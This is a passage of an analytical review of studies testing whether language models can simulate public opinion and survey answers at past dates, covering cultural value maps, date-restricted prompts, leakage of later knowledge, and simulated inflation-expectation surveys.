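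Daryani and colleagues asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option on every question. They repeated the request ten times, averaged the results and applied the same formula. One prompt described only "a population of adults", another named a country, and another named both the country and the year of a particular survey. Some surveys left out sensitive questions, so the positions of nine countries are based on fewer than the full thirteen components. Iraq's position is based on only eight.

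### Accurate for the latest survey

When the prompt named no country, the models' answers lay on average 0.49 to 0.62 from countries' latest surveyed positions. Naming the country reduced the distance to 0.153 for Gemini, 0.177 for Claude, 0.193 for GPT-5.5 and 0.238 for Qwen. Placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of about 0.40, which is larger than all four of these distances, so the models clearly have information about how countries differ.

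The models' accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five places with the largest errors. A shortage of text probably doesn't fully explain these errors, because most of these places have official languages that are well represented on the web.

Three models placed countries too far towards self-expression: Qwen by 0.118, GPT-5.5 by 0.085 and Claude by 0.043. The models' average rating for the justifiability of homosexuality was 4.32, compared with 3.58 among respondents, and their average for abortion was 4.14, compared with 3.23. Attitude leakage could produce errors like these. But Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 also placed countries about 0.05 too far towards tradition on the other axis, so their errors did not all make countries look more modern than they were.

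Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt changed the average error by less than 0.01 for every model. GPT-5.5 showed a small typical gain of 0.016 in one statistical test, but it did not hold up when Daryani and colleagues resampled the countries. With four models tested, at least one would show a result that strong by chance about one time in ten.

Daryani and colleagues conclude that the year in the prompt has no effect of its own, but they compared prompts with and without a year only for the newest survey. A prompt without a year already implies roughly the present, so adding the date could change little. Saha and colleagues found their clearest benefit for older years. The year must also have some effect on where the models place a country on the map, because the placements moved between dated prompts that differed in almost nothing else.

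### Too little movement in some countries, too much in others

Daryani and colleagues measured movement by drawing a straight line from a country's position in its earliest survey to its position in the latest, and did the same for the model's dated predictions. As before, a cosine compares the directions of the two lines, and a ratio compares the predicted movement with the real one. They counted 36 countries as having moved and found that the other four hardly moved. Ten of the 36, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, followed a path with a clear direction.

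| Model | Direction, median | Within 45° of the true direction | Ratio, 36 countries that moved | Ratio, 10 with a clear direction | Movement in the 4 that hardly moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.097 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.89 | 67% | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.87 | 69% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.113 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.77 | 56% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.145 |

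The models got the broad direction right in most cases. Their directions fell within 45 degrees of the true one for at least half of the countries, compared with the quarter expected by chance.

The ratios for the ten countries whose values moved in a clear direction are the better guide to how much change the models captured. If a country's values shift and then partly shift back, they end up close to where they started, so even a small predicted movement can produce a high ratio. In the ten countries, where this problem is small, the typical prediction covered 45 to 68 per cent of the real distance. That is more than the roughly 30 per cent that Llama captured on single questions, but the two studies differ in models, questions and measure, and any of these could explain the gap.

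The models sometimes overestimated how far a country moved. Across all four models and the 36 countries that moved, more than a quarter of the predicted movements were longer than the real ones. All four models also predicted too much movement for Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, the countries that hardly moved. The latter result rests on only four countries and depends on the limit Daryani and colleagues set for "hardly moved", a path of 0.13 units per decade. A limit of 0.10 would have left two countries in the group, and 0.16 would have put at least twelve in it.

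A model could make both errors by simply shifting every country a moderate distance towards secular and self-expression values, the direction in which nearly every country in the sample moved over this period. It would move the fast-changing countries too little and the stable ones too much, but still get most directions right.

### Does a model place the change in the right years?

Daryani and colleagues tested whether the timing of a model's predicted changes mattered, in order to separate information about a country's own path from a general assumption of modernization. They split each path into steps between consecutive surveys. A country surveyed in 2001, 2006, 2012 and 2023 has three steps, and the model's dated predictions give three steps for the same periods.

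They measured the cosine between the model's step and the real step in each period and averaged the results. They then shuffled the model's steps, so that its prediction for 2001 to 2006 might be compared with what happened between 2012 and 2023, and calculated the average again. The timing score is the difference:

$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{p}_k,\mathbf{g}_k)-\overline{C}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

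Here $\mathbf{p}_k$ and $\mathbf{g}_k$ are the predicted and real steps in period $k$, and $\overline{C}_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the average cosine over the possible orders, including the true one. Shuffling keeps a model's general direction and removes only the link between each step and its years. If the model has the timing right, shuffling should lower its agreement with the surveys.

Suppose a country became more secular between its first two surveys and more self-expressive between the next two. One hypothetical model predicts that the country became both more secular and more self-expressive in each period, and another predicts the real sequence.

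| Prediction | Average cosine in the true order | With the steps swapped | Average of both orders | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same diagonal step twice | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| More secular, then more self-expressive | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model with the diagonal steps matches the surveys fairly well, but none of that match depends on the dates. The real models were closer to this one. The brackets below give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

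| Model | Cosine in the true order | Shuffled | Timing score, 36 countries | Timing score, 14 countries with four surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.404 | 0.281 | 0.123 [0.047, 0.203] | 0.204 [0.066, 0.338] |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.085 [0.001, 0.173] | 0.158 [0.017, 0.300] |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.049 [−0.019, 0.114] | 0.101 [0.012, 0.200] |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.003 [−0.051, 0.064] | 0.028 [−0.060, 0.114] |

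Even for Gemini, about 70 per cent of the agreement remained after the shuffling. Gemini was the only model whose score stayed above zero in every version of the test, including one without the nine countries that lacked some components. Claude's result is fragile, because its interval includes zero if Iraq alone is left out. GPT-5.5 passed only in the countries with four surveys. Qwen never passed, although it captured more of the distance than any other model. A high movement ratio is therefore poor evidence that a model has information about a particular country's history.

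The countries with four surveys offer a better test because their steps can be ordered in six ways instead of two. But part of their higher score comes simply from having three steps rather than two. Shuffling leaves a given step in its own period half the time with two steps and a third of the time with three, so a model with equally good information would score a third higher with three. Gemini's results imply a score of about 0.07 in the countries with three surveys. The extra step would raise that to about 0.10, so most of the rise to 0.204 in the countries with four surveys has some other cause.

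No individual country gave a statistically significant result for any model. None could have, because with only six possible orders, the true one will match best by chance at least one time in six.

A low score does not prove that a model merely assumes modernization. The cosine ignores the length of each step, so if a country moved in a straight line, even a perfect prediction would score zero. This would be true even if the model correctly placed most of the change in a single decade. A model also gets no credit for predicting a country's overall direction if it gets the dates wrong. Comparing a model's path for one country with the real paths of other countries would show how much of the agreement is specific to that country.

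### Six countries that turned back

The assumption that countries modernize steadily fails when a country's values reverse course. Daryani and colleagues identified six such reversals, in India, Jordan, Indonesia, Zimbabwe, Japan and South Korea. They resampled the respondents to check that sampling error had not created the reversals, and they redrew each path with a separate pair of value indices developed by Welzel. They excluded Vietnam, which had looked like a seventh case, because its path was almost straight on those indices.

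The angle between the steps before and after the bend measures the reversal. It is 0 degrees if the country continues straight ahead and 180 if it goes directly back. In the table below, the percentage after each model's angle is the combined length of its two steps as a share of the combined length of the real ones.

| Country | Real turn | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
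|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 169° | 162° (48%) | 67° (47%) | 15° (33%) | 43° (68%) |
| Jordan | 169° | 72° (59%) | 179° (54%) | 9° (22%) | 99° (24%) |
| Indonesia | 165° | 26° (54%) | 49° (44%) | 174° (54%) | 69° (50%) |
| Zimbabwe | 146° | 150° (19%) | 33° (19%) | 59° (15%) | 36° (25%) |
| Japan | 129° | 173° (79%) | 169° (44%) | 138° (61%) | 38° (43%) |
| South Korea | 129° | 105° (86%) | 47° (64%) | 2° (75%) | 7° (89%) |

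Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's predicted path turned by at least 120 degrees and covered at least half of the real distance. Only four of the 24 predictions met both conditions: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. For South Korea, GPT-5.5 and Qwen predicted most of the distance but hardly any turn, as a model would if it just extended the earlier trend.

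Seven of the 24 predictions included a sharp turn (at least 120 degrees) of any length, three of them for Japan. This is weak evidence that the models had information about the reversals, because steps in random directions would produce a sharp turn a third of the time, or in about eight predictions. But models don't move at random, and those that tend to continue in one direction should turn sharply less often. It would help to know how often the same models predicted sharp turns for countries whose values kept moving in one direction.

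That comparison matters most for Claude, whose estimated paths turned by a median of 128 degrees at the six bends, compared with 37 to 58 for the other models. Daryani and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude detected the timing of reversals more often. But Claude's estimates also moved the least overall, and when two steps are short, a small error in either can greatly change the angle between them. For Zimbabwe, Claude's path turned by almost exactly the right amount but covered less than a fifth of the actual distance.

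### Which year is the default?

Earlier work had suggested that models reflect recent opinion. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models' answers with the fifth, sixth and seventh waves of the World Values Survey, which cover roughly 2005 to 2022. They used 75 questions common to all three waves. Their standard prompt asked how humans might respond, without naming a country or a year. They scored alignment as 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions. Alignment was highest with the newest wave, but they plotted the scores by wave without giving the figures, so how much higher it was is uncertain.

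Liu and colleagues chose countries in a way that favoured that result. For each of five models, they used data from the newest wave and kept only countries that the model matched about as well as the average of all human answers did, within 0.02 on the alignment score. That left five to eight countries per model, mostly wealthy ones such as Australia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. If some of those matches were close by luck, the luck would not carry over to the older waves, so the scores there would be lower even for a model with no leaning towards the present.

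Liu and colleagues suggest that models resemble recent opinion because the people who rate their answers in post-training live in the present and because the internet holds more text from recent years. Both explanations are plausible, but they tested neither. A model that generally gives liberal answers would also come closest to the newest survey wave in countries that had grown more liberal, even if it had no information about dates.

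Daryani and colleagues gave the model a country but not a year, then found which survey was closest to its answer. They did this for the 36 countries whose values had shifted.

| Model | Countries where the newest survey was nearest | Average lag behind the newest survey | Average distance to the newest survey | To the survey before it | To the one before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 (36%) | 7.0 years | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.227 |
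| GPT-5.5 | 15 (42%) | 6.0 years | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20 (56%) | 4.5 years | 0.155 | 0.186 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 21 (58%) | 4.7 years | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0.316 |

On average, the newest survey is closest to every model's answers, which agrees with Liu and colleagues. When countries are compared one at a time, however, the newest survey is the best match in as few as 36 per cent of cases. Both results can be true because large differences affect an average more than small ones. For example, if a model's answer is 0.10 nearer to the newest survey than to the previous one in one country, and 0.02 nearer to the previous one in three others, the newest survey is closer by 0.01 on average but is the best match in only one country out of four. For Claude, the newest survey was closer than the previous one by only 0.004.

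The percentages also depend on how many surveys are available, because a random choice is more likely to land on the newest when there are fewer. Of the 36 countries, 22 had three surveys and 14 had four, so a random choice would be expected to pick the newest in

$$\frac{22\times\tfrac13+14\times\tfrac14}{36}\approx 30\%$$

of them, or about 11 countries. Claude's 13 is no real evidence of a leaning towards the present, since a random choice would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. It would match GPT-5.5's 15 about one time in ten, but would reach the 20 and 21 of Gemini and Qwen only about once in a thousand tries. Saha and colleagues found that the newest year was closest in 46 to 48 per cent of undated cases, which looks like a stronger leaning than Claude's, but many of their questions had only two survey years.

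Adding an older survey can lower the percentage of a model's answers that match the newest survey, even if the model doesn't change. South Korea has surveys from 2001, 2005, 2010 and 2018. An answer closest to the 2010 survey doesn't count as a match for the newest one. If only the 2001 and 2018 surveys were available, the same answer could easily count as a match.

The lag of 4.5 to 7.0 years needs similar caution. It can't be negative, because there is no survey after the newest one. If a model's answers were centred on the present but contained some error, errors towards the past would therefore add to the lag without being offset by errors in the other direction. Choosing a survey at random would give an average lag of 1.19 surveys. Claude's lag was 0.97 surveys and GPT-5.5's was 0.89, with confidence intervals that both extend to about 1.19. Gemini, at 0.67, and Qwen, at 0.69, were clearly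 closer to the present than a random choice.

Prompt wording could also shift the default date. Daryani and colleagues used one wording throughout. They cite Liu and colleagues, who altered their own prompts and found correlations above 0.96 between how well a model matched each country before and after the change. But Liu and colleagues changed the order of the answer options and the worked examples and did not rephrase the instructions. The correlations would also stay high if the match became worse by the same amount in every country.

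An error in the level of a model's answers can look like a preference for a particular date. Qwen matched the newest survey most often, but it was also the only model to place countries too far towards the modern end of both axes. Most countries had moved in that direction, so this error would bring Qwen's answers closer to the newest surveys. This explanation is more likely for Qwen than for Gemini, because Qwen had no timing score, while Gemini had the smallest errors and the strongest evidence of timing.

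## Experiments that tell a model to ignore everything after a date

Naming a year had only a small effect on models' answers to questions about values. A stronger method, the date restriction, also tells the model not to use anything that came later. In *AI As A Time Machine*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hopes to use this method to learn what people thought in 1850 or 1789.

A date restriction changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights as they were. Let $\theta_T$ be the weights that a model learned from text up to its training cutoff $T$, and let $r_t$ be the instruction to ignore everything after an earlier date $t$. The researcher hopes that

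$$P_{\theta_T}(a\mid q,\,r_t)\;\approx\;P_{\theta_t}(a\mid q)$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights that the same training would have produced if the text had stopped at $t$. The instruction can lead the model to withhold a fact whose date it has learned. But the later text also strengthened associations that carry no date. Text from after 2020 links offices with video calls and factories with missing parts, and those links can make an answer more likely even if the model never mentions the pandemic. People have a similar difficulty, which psychologists call hindsight bias: once they know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was.

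### Facts, words and consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested date restrictions on three sets of questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* The first has 675 questions about facts that changed, such as who is president of the United States. The second has 303 words that are new or have gained a new meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, a model should interpret "TikTok" as the sound of a clock rather than a video platform.

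The remaining 689 questions concern the consequences of later events. For example, the model must give the year of the Tokyo Olympics with a cutoff of 2018. The pandemic delayed the Games to 2021, but someone in 2018 would have said 2020. The model has to disregard the pandemic even though the question mentions neither it nor a delay.

On average, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B succeeded on 82.5 per cent of the facts, 70.0 per cent of the words and 19.2 per cent of the consequences. Gao and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each cell below gives the success rates, in per cent, for two wordings of the restriction.

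| Model | Facts | Words | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1 / 84.6 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 72.3 / 70.1 |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9 / 88.7 | 56.8 / 61.7 | 47.8 / 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6 / 76.4 | 57.8 / 57.1 | 15.2 / 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 / 86.5 | 74.6 / 69.3 | 14.4 / 20.1 |

The reasoning models did far better on consequences and about the same on everything else. A model can get the Olympics question right by working out that the Games come every four years, which reasoning gives it a chance to do.

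For facts and consequences, "success" means that the model's answer changed when the restriction was added. This is a weak standard, because a model could recall the event, compare its date with the cutoff and then answer as if the event were missing from its training data. That would count as a success even though the model used the knowledge. The standard can also be too harsh. If a model already answers "2020" without the restriction, it should give the same answer with it, but the test records that as a failure.

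For words, the researchers turned each definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how close the model's definition $o$ was to the old and new meanings:

$$s(o)=\frac{\cos(o,m_{\text{old}})}{\cos(o,m_{\text{old}})+\cos(o,m_{\text{new}})}$$

The restriction counts as a success if it raises $s$ by any amount. A model could still define TikTok as a video platform and pass, as long as the new wording was slightly closer to the ticking clock. If the restriction only reworded definitions at random, $s$ would rise about half the time, and the success rates of 57 to 62 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and o3 are not far above that.

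### Recalling the cutoff before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, reused these questions but measured consequences more strictly, requiring the model to choose the answer that was correct under the cutoff. With a plain date restriction, about a quarter of Llama-3.3-70B's changed answers and about a tenth of GPT-4o's were wrong.

They also tried to improve the prompt. In one version, the model first states its cutoff in a short sentence. In another, it first recalls a relevant fact from before the cutoff and the year it dates from. Using both, in that order, usually worked best. The table compares this combination with the plain restriction and with the common request to "think step by step". The first three columns of figures give the percentage of consequence questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage whose answer changed.

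| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.3-70B, historical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date restriction only | 39.0 / 51.4 | 50.5 / 56.7 | 61.6 / 68.3 | 72.0 |
| With step-by-step thinking | 32.6 / 41.6 | 25.1 / 28.6 | 61.2 / 67.4 | 82.2 |
| With cutoff and fact recalled first | 58.6 / 65.1 | 66.4 / 74.0 | 70.2 / 81.9 | 89.5 |

Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o got a third of the questions wrong. The comparison between prompts is more trustworthy than the percentages, which differ widely between studies. With the same basic restriction and the same changed-answer measure, GPT-4o scored 14.4 per cent on consequences in Gao and colleagues' study and 56.7 per cent in Asai and colleagues' study. On facts, it scored 85.5 per cent in the first and 64.7 per cent in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that all their models answered correctly without a restriction.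 That removes cases where keeping the same answer was correct, so it should raise the score on consequences, but it doesn't obviously explain the lower score on facts.

The last column comes from a new test with 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. The model was given a cutoff zero to nine years before an event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. Asai and colleagues used only events the model could date correctly, so a "yes" meant the restriction had failed. Under the plain restriction, Llama-3.3-70B was right 67.3 per cent of the time when the cutoff fell in the year of the event and 74.9 per cent when it fell nine years earlier.

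The correct answer in this test is always "no", so a model that denied every event would score 100 per cent. Some of the improvement from the better prompts could therefore come from the model saying "no" more often, regardless of when the event happened. Adding questions about events before the cutoff, where the correct answer is "yes", would check for this. To simulate a respondent in 1996, a model has to recall the events of 1995 as well as ignore those after 1996.

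### Catching knowledge of the future

A test for leakage is meaningful only if the model has the later knowledge. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore first asked models about roughly 300 unexpected events, such as disasters and election results, without any restriction. They kept the events that a model could date exactly, then told it that the date was a week, a month or a year before the event and asked again. Since nobody could have given the date in advance, they counted a correct date as leakage.

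The table gives the percentage of answers that leaked at each of the three distances. In the self-check, the model reviewed its first answer for information from after the date and had to redo the answer if it found any.

| Model | Told only the date | Told not to use later information | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3 / 34.0 / 12.1 | 38.0 / 9.5 / 3.5 | 34.1 / 22.3 / 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3 / 34.8 / 27.9 | 26.7 / 5.3 / 1.9 | 2.7 / 4.2 / 4.2 |
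| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4 / 96.6 / 86.1 | 97.7 / 94.4 / 71.7 | 20.0 / 7.1 / 3.8 |

Explicitly telling GPT-4o and Claude to ignore later information clearly reduced leakage more than giving a date alone, but it did almost nothing for Gemini at dates closer to the event. Leakage was usually worst a week before the event. If the same holds for surveys, simulating opinion just before a shock is riskier than simulating opinion from the previous year. The test is artificial in that the question itself reveals that the event will happen.

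A model that stops using later facts may still not answer as an informed person would have at the earlier date. In another task, Liu, Wei and colleagues asked models to predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, and counted any prediction within 3 per cent of the real price as leakage. Telling GPT-4o to ignore later information cut its leakage from 86.6 to 7.2 per cent, but raised the average distance between its predictions and human analysts' forecasts from 72 to 491 dollars.

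The restriction also worked poorly when a model had to produce a list. When asked for notable computer science papers published before a cutoff, the models included later ones in at least 38 per cent of cases under every prompt. For GPT-4o, the figure never fell below 80 per cent. Liu, Wei and colleagues suggest that a paper's date is a minor detail in the training text compared with its content. The date of an opinion is probably also a minor detail compared with its content in most cases.

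An earlier work, by Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, had set out the logic of such tests. Suppose a researcher predicts an outcome $Y_{t+1}$ from what was known at time $t$. The outcome has a predictable part $\mu$ and a remainder $\varepsilon$ that nothing known at time $t$ could predict:

$$Y_{t+1}=\mu+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

If the model's predictions $\hat\mu$ correlate with $\varepsilon$, the model must be using later information. To test for this, they needed outcomes that were almost entirely $\varepsilon$, so they chose very close US House elections. They gave Llama-2-70B the biographies of both candidates, told it to use only information from before election day, and asked who was more likely to win. In races with a margin of 0.5 to 2 per cent, it picked the winner 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.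 This is strong evidence of leakage as long as the biographies contained no hint of who won.

In their other test, Sarkar and Vafa gave the model excerpts from 1,000 company earnings calls, all from September to November 2019, and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which didn't exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 12.2 per cent of the answers. When they told the model to consider only information up to the call, the term still appeared in 6.8 per cent.

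They looked for subtler effects by repeating the exercise with calls from 2018. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2 per cent of the risks predicted for 2019 and 8.0 per cent of those for 2020. When they added "supply chain" to the list, the figures were 19.7 and 26.6 per cent. The comparison that includes "supply chain" is weaker evidence, because companies might have had other reasons to worry more about supply chains in late 2019, such as the trade dispute between the United States and China.

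Removing dates from the text doesn't solve the problem either. When Sarkar and Vafa deleted years and months from earnings calls, GPT-4's guesses at the year still had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual year. They also point out that their tests can prove leakage, for example when an answer about 2019 mentions COVID-19, but can't rule it out.

### Surveys of people in the past

Despite these problems, *Chrono-Sampling* (Tamaki and Littvay, 2024), a pilot study, used date restrictions to simulate respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, as far back as the Reagan era. It combined these restrictions, called "time-gating", with "Clio contexts", which give each simulated respondent a detailed backstory. The simulated answers reproduced how people's views of the economy's past and future shifted with political and economic conditions.

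Supplying context is reasonable because it gives the model material from the period instead of only forbidding later material, but this makes the result harder to attribute to the date restriction. Anyone writing a backstory for 1984 today knows which events of that time turned out to matter, so the context can add hindsight. Tamaki and Littvay also emphasize relationships between answers, which a model can reproduce while getting the share of people who hold each view wrong.

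Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, made a more detailed attempt to simulate inflation expectations. They gave GPT-4.1 the characteristics of 200 real respondents to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey. They told the model that it was answering in a particular month and should respond as a typical person might, without relying on later events or looking up official figures.

To check for hindsight, they asked whether each of the 200 personas knew of six major events, with the simulated date set shortly before and after each one. None knew of the September 11 attacks in August 2001, and all did in October. The results were equally clear for the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Because the check includes dates after each event, it would at least catch a model that denied knowing about every event.

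A few personas knew of events before they happened. In August 2008, 5 per cent knew of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, which came in September. In January 2020, 5 per cent knew that COVID-19 had been declared a global pandemic, which happened in March. Wu and colleagues attribute this to earlier news coverage, but that can't explain knowledge of a declaration that nobody had made. Their slides from March 2026 move the date of the COVID-19 event to January 2020, and 5 per cent of the personas then knew of it in December 2019, before the disease had its name. In each case, 5 per cent is only about ten of 200 personas, and real respondents also sometimes claim to know of things that don't exist.

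The larger problem is that the check uses direct questions about each event, and Gao and colleagues found restrictions most effective on questions of that kind. A model can answer as if it had no knowledge of the inflation of 2022 and still be influenced by it when it predicts prices in 2021.

### Comparison with a human experiment

Wu and colleagues then repeated an experiment by Weber and colleagues, who had surveyed 15,000 to 20,000 Americans in each of ten rounds between 2018 and 2023. Respondents predicted inflation for the next year, and some then received a piece of information: the latest inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's target or its forecast. Everyone then gave a new prediction. For people who received information $j$, the new prediction depends on the old one as follows:

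$$\text{new}=\alpha+\delta_j+(\beta+\gamma_j)\times\text{old}+\text{error}$$

For people who received no information, $\delta_j$ and $\gamma_j$ are zero. The ratio $\gamma_j/\beta$ measures how much weight people moved from their old prediction to the new information. A ratio of −1 means they abandon their old prediction, and 0 means they rely on it as much as the uninformed group does. Weber and colleagues found that people responded strongly to information when inflation was low and hardly at all when it was high, presumably because people already pay attention to inflation when it is high. The ratio therefore rises towards 0 as inflation rises, which makes the two positively correlated.

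The simulated respondents showed the same pattern. The table gives the correlations, including two further runs from the slides of March 2026.

| Respondents | Latest inflation rate | Target | Forecast | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1, original 200 personas | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1, a new draw of 200 personas | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
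| GPT-5.1 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Wu and colleagues interpret their higher correlations as a sign that the simulated survey has less random noise than the human one. The further runs make this doubtful. Drawing new personas, with nothing else changed, reduced the overall correlation from 0.79 to 0.53, slightly below the human figure. Each correlation for a single kind of information is also based on only six to ten survey rounds. The model reproduced the general pattern much better than the results of particular rounds. When Wu and colleagues compared the ratios for people and for GPT-4.1 round by round, the correlation was 0.62 for the latest inflation rate and 0.71 for the target, but −0.24 for the forecast and only 0.31 overall.

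The predictions that respondents gave before receiving any information also followed the real ones. Across survey rounds, the typical simulated prediction was

$$\text{simulated}=1.05\times\text{real}-0.86$$

so when the median American expected inflation of 3 per cent, the median persona expected about 2.3. Wu and colleagues went on to simulate more than 50 rounds back to 1990. Average predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the University of Michigan's long-running consumer survey. For the experiment itself, there is no human result to compare with before 2018.

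### Would it work if the future were unknown?

GPT-4.1's training text runs to June 2024, after the last of these surveys. Americans' inflation expectations rose and fell with actual inflation, so a model that has learned the inflation rates could predict those expectations well without simulating how people formed them.

One way to test for leakage, meaning the use of information from after the stated date, is to ask about a future that no training text covers. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time. These were largely inaccurate and out of date, although forecasts that simulated a past date through the prompt had been about as good as those from standard methods. Leakage could explain this gap, but so could a lack of recent information. A model asked in real time has no text from the most recent months, while a model told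 to answer as of 2019 was trained on plenty of text about 2018 and 2019. The abstract uses the word "stale", which suggests that the lack of recent information contributed to the errors, so the gap can't be attributed to leakage alone. *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026) avoids leakage in a different way, by using a model whose training ended before the inflation it had to judge.

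*Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025), an unpublished working paper from Yale University, challenges the date-restricted surveys more directly, though its results have less standing than those of a peer-reviewed study. Rillo repeated the awareness check with a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a cutoff of June 2010. The model correctly answered that it was unaware of Trump being elected president. But its reasoning included the fact that he was elected in 2016, which it treated as still in the future, so it had used knowledge it was supposed to lack to give the right answer.

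Rillo then asked two models to forecast inflation and list economic risks as of June 2018 and June 2019, collecting 250 responses from each model for each date. For June 2019, "COVID-19" or "pandemic" appeared in 0.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's final answers. When he included the reasoning text, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

He also reports 95.6 per cent for a wider list of terms, including "supply chain", but this greatly overstates the leakage. Terms from the same list appeared in 79.6 per cent of the responses from the 2018 cutoff, which concerned a year without a pandemic, so most of these matches were probably ordinary worries about business. For the other model, Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 40.8 to 24.4 per cent between the two dates. The 11.6 per cent figure is the better estimate, because the narrower terms never appeared in the 2018 responses.

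### Why reasoning looks good in one test and bad in another

Reasoning raised the score on consequences in Gao and colleagues' test, but it raised the leakage rate in Rillo's. Much of the conflict comes from which part of the model's output each test checks. Suppose a model writes that the pandemic delayed the Tokyo Olympics, that this happened after the cutoff, and that the answer must therefore be 2020. Gao and colleagues would record a success because they check only the final answer, while Rillo, who searches the reasoning for "pandemic", would record a leak.

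Asai and colleagues' results show that the type of question also matters. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its correct answers on questions about consequences, while it helped Llama-3.3-70B on questions about historical events. To deny an 1805 battle under a cutoff of 1800, a model only has to recall the date and compare two numbers, and writing the date down helps. On a question about consequences, writing down what really happened puts the outcome the model should ignore into the text it continues from. Asai and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it.

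DeepSeek-R1 and o3 still did well on consequences. Their training in reasoning may make them better at returning to the cutoff after they recall a later event, whereas GPT-4o was only asked to write out its steps. But the two studies selected different questions, so comparing their scores can't show whether the training made the difference.

In a simulated survey, a mention of the pandemic in the model's reasoning is harmless if the answer is the same as it would have been without that knowledge. Whether the knowledge changed the answer is easy to judge when the answer is a year, but much harder when it is the percentage of people who worried about disease in 2019. If the model lowers its estimate to correct for the pandemic, the correction can still be too large or too small.

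### Too little difference between people

Rillo's other main finding, which would be a problem even without leakage, is that his simulation reproduced average predictions better than it reproduced the differences between individuals. He used Llama-3-8B to simulate 200 respondents to the New York Fed's survey every month for 13 months. Each persona had a real respondent's characteristics and, in most cases, a news article from that person's area. The average simulated prediction followed the real average fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 for inflation and 0.47 for house prices. The table shows how much of the variation in answers depends on who is answering and how much on the month.

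| Share of variation explained by | Inflation, people | Inflation, simulated | House prices, people | House prices, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The individual | 47.2% | 6.0% | 52.3% | 3.1% |
| The month | 1.8% | 36.9% | 3.0% | 63.8% |

Real people tend to remain optimists or pessimists, while the simulated ones changed their minds together. Even the 6.0 per cent exaggerates the differences between personas. With 200 personas and 2,600 answers, each persona's average would vary somewhat by chance alone. If the personas had no lasting differences at all, the share explained by the individual would still be about

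$$(1-0.369)\times\frac{199}{2587}\approx 4.9\%$$

for inflation, and 2.8 per cent for house prices by the same calculation. The simulated figures are barely higher. The comparison with people isn't perfectly fair, because the human figures cover 2013 to 2024 and the simulation covers a year in which inflation changed quickly. But that can't explain why the personas hardly differed within a month.

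Demographic differences also nearly disappeared among the simulated respondents. Men in the real survey expected inflation to be 2.07 points lower than women did, after adjustment for age, education and income. The gap between simulated men and women was 0.20 points. Real respondents with a college degree expected inflation to be 3.63 points lower than those without any college education did, and the simulated respondents showed no such difference.

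Leakage probably doesn't explain why the personas agreed with each other so much, because they agreed just as much in the last three months of the simulation, which fell after the end of the model's training text. Rillo found similar results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results also fit Jang and colleagues' finding that post-trained models repeatedly return nearly the same answer. A date restriction can't supply the missing variety, so at best it can give the average opinion at a past date. Getting the full response distribution would require another method, such as asking the model for percentages.

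### Attitudes have no date of discovery

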